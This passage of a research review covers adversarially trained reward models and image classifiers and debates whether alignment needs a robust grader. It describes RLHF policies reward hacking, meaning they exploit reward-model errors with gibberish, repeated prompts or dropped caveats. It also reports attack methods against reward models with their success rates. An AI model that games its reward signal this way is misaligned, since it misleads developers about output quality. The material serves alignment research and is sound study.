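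Yin and colleagues point out that the ideal classifier gives common and rare images the same energy, so it doesn't prefer typical dogs to very odd ones. They also acknowledge that real training departs from the theory, because the search takes a limited number of steps and doesn't reach the lowest energy. They think this helps, since searches from different starting pictures then end in different places and produce varied images. But it also means that the guarantee doesn't apply to the classifiers they trained. If the energy were truly constant, extra steps would do no harm, so there would be no need to choose how many to take.

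### Searches outside the training

Whether DAT makes a classifier safe to optimize against depends on how the classifier responds to searches unlike those used in training. The experiments include a few partial tests of this. To generate images, Yin and colleagues used fewer but larger steps than in training, and for most networks the total path was longer.

| Network | Longest training search | Search for generating pictures |
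|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, *T* = 50 | 50 steps of 0.1, at most 5 | 35 steps of 0.2, at most 7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, *T* = 30 | 30 steps of 2, at most 60 | 14 steps of 8, at most 112 |
| ImageNet, wide ResNet, *T* = 65 | 65 steps of 2, at most 130 | 19 steps of 8, at most 152 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L, *T* = 110 | 110 steps of 3, at most 330 | 36 steps of 8, at most 288 |

The pictures were still good, so the training carries over to moderately longer paths with coarser steps. But every path used a number of steps that gave good pictures. A search that takes ten times as many steps, uses momentum, or restarts many times and keeps the best result is a harder test. Yin and colleagues report no check of their long searches comparable to the 100,000 random restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran for ordinary adversarial training.

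The evidence is less favourable for other starting points. Yin and colleagues measured how well each classifier's confidence separates real test pictures from uniform noise. Each cell gives the AUROC first on unaltered noise, then on noise changed by an attack with an L2 budget of 1 for the CIFAR networks and 3 for ImageNet. The DAT classifiers in this test had trained on searches that started from photographs.

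| Training data | Adversarial training | DAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.79 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.63 |

On two of the three datasets, DAT made the classifier worse at this. The CIFAR-100 classifier was more confident about unoptimized noise than about a real test picture 60% of the time. DAT also made the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers overconfident in general. For the wide ResNet on ImageNet, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7 points to 34.7.

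These results use the probability of the most likely class, which the theory doesn't cover. When Yin and colleagues used the energy instead on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against noise was 0.9995 before the attack and 0.9983 after it. But on photographs of house numbers, the energy did much worse than the probability, with an AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.96. A cautious user would check both scores. The paper doesn't give energy results for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

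Even the attacked versions are a mild test, because an attack that moves noise by 1 or 3 is far shorter than the searches in training, and shorter still than the searches that produced the pictures. The test shows how the classifier responds to inputs near noise, but it does not show where a long search from noise would end if the classifier had been trained only on searches from photographs.

A good FID doesn't settle these questions, because it describes a whole set of pictures and would hardly change if 50 of the 50,000 were nonsense. Someone who generates pictures for fun can throw away one bad result in a thousand, but an optimizer that keeps only the highest-scoring result may keep the bad one. If each search has a one in a thousand chance of ending at nonsense that scores above every good picture, a program that runs a thousand searches and returns the best result will return nonsense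 about 63% of the time, even if the classifier's FID is excellent.

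## Adversarially trained reward models for language models

Developers of language models routinely train a reward model, which reads an answer and returns a score that predicts how much people would like it. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, which is a search for answers that a learned predicate accepts. Since 2025, several groups have tried to make reward models safer to optimize against by training them on their own mistakes.

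### How a reward model trains a language model

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer people preferred. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_\ell)\big)$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_\ell$ is the rejected one and σ is the logistic function. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that people prefer the first answer. The loss only constrains the scores of answers like those in the dataset, just as ordinary classifier training mainly constrains the outputs on photographs.

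In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

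where π is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model it started as, and β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_0$. The KL term averages, over the answers the policy now writes, the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become.

If training reached the exact optimum, the policy's probability for each answer would be proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. With β = 0.1, if one answer scores a point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 22,000. The penalty therefore keeps bad answers rare if the original model almost never wrote them, unless the reward model overrates them by enough. Such overrated answers can then dominate the policy's output.

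In RLHF, reward hacking means that the policy has found bad answers that the reward model scores highly. Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI notes in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that language reward models give high scores to gibberish, and that this is why training needs the KL penalty.

### Training on the answers a hostile policy finds

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find a reward model's mistakes, much as a search can find distant images for training a classifier. Every image found by such a search can be labeled unreal, but a high-scoring answer may simply be good, so the method needs a way to recognize bad answers without asking people. It uses a second reward model. If the model under attack scores an answer highly and the second one scores it very low, the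 answer is probably unusual and probably poor.

The attacking policy earns

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_1$ is the reward model under attack and $R_2$ is the second, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers to the prompt, and $C$ is large enough to make any answer below that average a bad choice. The experiments used λ values of 8, 10 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that $R_1$ scores at 1 and $R_2$ at −2 gets 21, while an answer that both score at 1 gets −9.

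In a test with simulated human preferences, the attack using this full reward succeeded on 93% of prompts by a strict criterion. It succeeded on 16% when the two reward models had equal weights, and on none without the threshold.

They then kept an answer only if $R_1$ scored it above $T(x)$ and the disagreement between the two models was at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average on ordinary answers. A high cutoff is sensible because small disagreements are a poor indicator of quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the answers that the attack found.

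Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the best publicly available reward models. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the reward model's preferred answer was the worse of the two.

| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

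The first reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. These answers are similar to the noise that standard image classifiers accept, since any reader would immediately reject most of them.

To repair a reward model, they paired each bad answer with an ordinary answer of above-average score, labelled the ordinary one as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch on the combined data, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, a newly trained attacker no longer succeeded. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policies worse, perhaps because the pairs resemble one another.

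With real preference data, policies trained against the repaired models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary reward models. In the simulated setting, peak quality rose only a little, so the benefit came mostly from delaying the decline. Accuracy on a standard preference benchmark barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so accuracy on fixed examples was again a poor guide to behaviour under optimization. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

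Bukharin and colleagues adversarially trained only reward models with 8 billion parameters, though they also attacked larger ones. Their method misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate. Judging optimized images with a second network trained on the same photographs has the same weakness.

### Training on small edits

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, stayed closer to ordinary adversarial training. They started from answers already in the dataset and changed them slightly, in four ways:

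- random typing errors, and words deleted, duplicated or swapped;
- HotFlip, which uses the gradient to estimate which replacement of a token (a word or piece of a word) would raise the score most;
- an unrelated sentence inserted into the answer;
- one PGD step on the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the network.

For the first three, training adds a penalty of $w\cdot\max\big(0,\,R(x,y')-R(x,y)\big)^2$, where $y'$ is the edited answer and $w$ is a weight. An edit that lowers the score adds no penalty, and one that raises it by 0.5 adds $0.25w$. For the fourth, training minimizes the preference loss on both the original and the perturbed embeddings.

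The test attacks were much stronger than those used in training. Each one started with an answer that people had rejected and edited it for up to 512 steps, trying 256 variants at each step, until the reward model scored it above the preferred answer. The table gives the attack success rate against a reward model with 3 billion parameters and the average number of edits, counting each failure as 512.

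| Attack | Ordinary reward model | After combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and word changes | 93.3% (98 edits) | 62.7% (276 edits) |
| HotFlip replacements | 95.3% (94 edits) | 64.7% (272 edits) |
| Replacements proposed by a masked language model | 99.3% (49 edits) | 97.0% (83 edits) |
| Inserted sentence raises the score | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Combined training nearly eliminated the effect of inserted sentences and made the first two attacks considerably harder. The third attack still succeeded almost every time. It uses a model that predicts a missing word from its context, so its replacements fit the surrounding text better, and training had not included replacements of this kind. Tamber and colleagues also found that attacks with smaller budgets made the models look much more robust than they were, as weak attacks do for image classifiers.

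A reward model that resists small edits to an answer may still be vulnerable to a search over all answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{1021}$ possible answers of 200 tokens, and only about $10^{67}$ of them differ from a given answer in ten tokens or fewer. Training on edited answers covers neighbourhoods of this kind around the answers in the dataset, but an RLHF policy can write answers far from all of them.

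Tamber and colleagues tested this directly by running RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with reward models of the same sizes and KL penalties of β = 0.01 and β = 0.02. Policies trained against the hardened reward models tended to drift less from their starting point, and more hardening meant less drift.

Gemini 3 Flash, another language model, compared the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. Policies trained with the hardened reward models won about 46% of the comparisons against policies trained with the ordinary one, lost 39 to 43%, and tied the rest. The difference was statistically significant but small. By comparison, RLHF with the ordinary reward model beat the starting model by 55.5% to 39.2% at β = 0.01.

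Hardened reward models beat ordinary ones by about 4 points with the weaker penalty and 6 to 7 with the stronger one. If hardening mainly prevented reward hacking, we would expect it to help more with the weaker penalty, which gives the policy more freedom to hack. Either the weaker penalty still prevented most hacking, or the hardened reward models were better for some other reason.

The judge is also a weak point, because Tamber and colleagues report no human check of these comparisons. In the experiments of Bukharin and colleagues, Llama 3 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on one reward model, while people confirmed 83%. Part of that gap could come from the protocol, which counted a model's verdict only if it stayed the same when the two answers were swapped. Still, a model judge can miss errors that people see. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts understate the benefit of hardening if it has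 a weakness that hardening removed from the reward model, and overstate the quality of both policies if it has one that hardening left in place.

### Removing the penalty

A policy's drift is not a measure of its quality, as Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, showed by removing the KL penalty altogether. They fine-tuned a reward model to be pessimistic, which means that it gives low scores to its own favourite answers unless the preference data support them. Fine-tuning minimizes

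$$V_R(\text{best of }64)-V_R(\text{reference})+\kappa\,L_{\text{data}}(R)$$

$V_R$ is the average score under the current reward model. "Best of 64" means drawing 64 answers from the original language model and keeping the highest-scoring one. "Reference" is a model trained to imitate the dataset's answers. $L_{\text{data}}$ is the usual preference loss, weighted by κ. Without this term, the reward model could give every favourite answer a very low score.

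They then trained policies with 1 billion parameters to summarize texts, and a larger language model compared the policies' summaries with ones written by people. The table shows how often each policy's summary won, with the policy's KL divergence from the reference model in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

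The starting model won 25.6% of the time, so unrestricted optimization against the ordinary reward model made the policy far worse than before training. The same optimization against the pessimistic reward model produced a policy that performed well despite having moved far from the reference.

The pessimistic model stayed resistant well beyond the answers used in fine-tuning. Choosing the best of 64 draws makes any answer at most 64 times as probable, so the resulting distribution's KL divergence from the model that supplied the draws is at most about 4.2. The final policy's divergence was 114. The comparison is rough because the two figures are for models that sample with different amounts of randomness.

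However, the pessimistic model without a penalty scored only slightly higher than the ordinary one with a penalty, at 40.8% against 40.2%. The gap was larger on a second task, writing positive film reviews, at 98.3% against 91.8%. The judge on that task was also more reliable, since the same model had produced the preference labels and so defined the right answer. Both experiments used small models and limited training runs. An optimizer that ran much longer might still find errors.

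### Failures that remain in 2026

Reward models still sometimes prefer bad answers that are well written. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,203 pairs, each consisting of a good answer and a version with one deliberate flaw, such as a made-up authority or a missing step in the reasoning. For the legal and compliance questions, lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, a language model added the flaws without changing the length, and law students checked the results. Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models, which preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

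Results were much worse for some individual flaws. When the flawed answer lacked appropriate caveats, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time. A policy trained against that model would learn to drop caveats and give clear, fluent, overconfident answers, which are more like a recognizable image of the wrong thing than like noise.

Larger reward models were not reliably better. The largest model Liu and colleagues tested, with 20 billion parameters, scored below models with 3 and 8 billion. Tamber and colleagues also found that inserted sentences fooled larger versions of one family of reward models more often.

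Liu and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of its final internal activations. For each type of flaw, they took examples in which a reward model had preferred the flawed answer, found the average direction in which the activations differed, and removed that direction from the weights. The share of correct choices on the targeted types of flaw rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with about 7 for fine-tuning on similar examples.

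This test uses fixed pairs, so the results show errors that a search could exploit, but not which ones it would find. As far as the comparison shows, the eight models had not gone through the kinds of adversarial training described above, so their errors aren't evidence that such training fails. The strongest evidence that it fails is the 97% success rate of context-aware word replacements after combined training.

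### Gradients in text

Following a gradient in input space is harder for text than for images. A pixel can change by any small amount, but a small step from one token's embedding usually doesn't land on another token's embedding. RLHF avoids this problem by using only the reward model's scores for complete answers, so a reward model can be a good or bad training target regardless of its input gradients.

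The textual counterpart of perceptually aligned gradients would be reward-model gradients that favor token replacements readers recognize as improvements, such as correcting a mistake. The four reward-model studies didn't test whether such gradients exist. Tamber and colleagues trained with embedding gradients and with HotFlip, but they measured whether attacks succeeded and how many edits the attacks needed, not whether the edits made more sense when the attacked model was hardened.

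Their published examples show how one could mistake readability for alignment. They edited a passage about trees until a search engine's scoring model ranked it first for a question about whether caffeine is a narcotic. HotFlip's replacements were mostly nonsense. The masked language model's replacements formed readable sentences about coffee and muscles, but the claims were absurd. The readability came from the masked language model, just as a picture's realism can come from an image generator while a classifier steers it.

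### Whether alignment needs a robust grader

Safety researchers disagree more broadly about whether anyone should rely on optimizing against a learned score. Gleave says most proposals for making AI systems safe use helper models to train or check a main system. He argues that the main system will exploit a helper that supplies its training signal, because training rewards it for getting a higher score from the helper. In his judgment, the risk is high for reward models and for schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, and low to medium for imitation learning, where the system only copies examples.

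His main evidence that more capable AI won't solve the problem comes from Go. He and his colleagues trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and it beat KataGo in 97% of games. He gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI that transforms society arrives.

Gleave doubts that full robustness is near, so he favours alignment methods that tolerate weak helpers. These include using several independent checks, preventing the main system from querying them, and limiting how hard training optimizes. Another method is to reset the policy to an earlier version from time to time and continue training it with the latest, corrected helper, which then only has to avoid being exploited in the same way repeatedly.

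A commenter on a forum copy of Gleave's essay objected that RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model as long as people keep correcting it. In the commenter's view, the reward model only has to be right about the answers the current policy writes, and poor robustness just means people must supply more corrections. The reply was that the number of corrections might grow exponentially if people had to correct most errors one at a time, and that models had remained vulnerable after explicit adversarial training with practical amounts of computing.

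In later experiments, two rounds of about 1,000 corrections stopped the attack that Bukharin and colleagues used, which suggests that corrections can carry over to similar errors. But the hardened models of Tamber and colleagues still failed against a kind of edit that training had not covered.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects the goal of robust grading as unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, and they build it to care only about how many diamonds a very smart person would expect from its plans. The AI then has a reason to find plans that mislead that person. An AI that cared about diamonds themselves would have no such reason, because fooling its own judgement would produce fewer diamonds. On this view, the rewards have to be right in the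 situations that arise during training, but no grader has to withstand a search over every possible plan.

Turner's argument is about what a finished system aims at, whereas the reward-model results are about the training process. The summarizing policy whose win rate fell to 7.2% didn't have to aim at fooling its reward model, because the training algorithm kept whatever scored well. So even if Turner is right, training still needs a reward that is reliable on the answers it reaches, though this is a much weaker requirement than being reliable everywhere.

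The image experiments support Gleave's premise, since optimizing images against standard classifiers readily produced noise. They also support his preference for limits, because successful searches against robust classifiers usually depended on a good starting picture, a generator or a carefully chosen number of steps. They don't test Turner's claim about aims, but they show that a system can produce good results without maximizing a grader's score, since a diffusion model can draw a dog without a dog classifier. But when researchers then trained image generators on learned rewards, the generators scored highly with unrealistic pictures.

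Another version of the dispute began in 2022, when Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned the idea that a small error in an AI system's values would destroy everything people care about. She pointed to machine-generated faces. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a face look right, but image generators learn it well enough from examples that they don't leave out the nose.

Critics answered that a generator draws typical faces, whereas a powerful optimizer would look for the picture that maximizes a network's score for "face", which might not look like a face at all. Evidence from images supports both the observation and the objection. Generators produce convincing pictures of things that nobody can define, but even robust classifiers confidently misclassified noise when a search started from noise and stopped only at high confidence.
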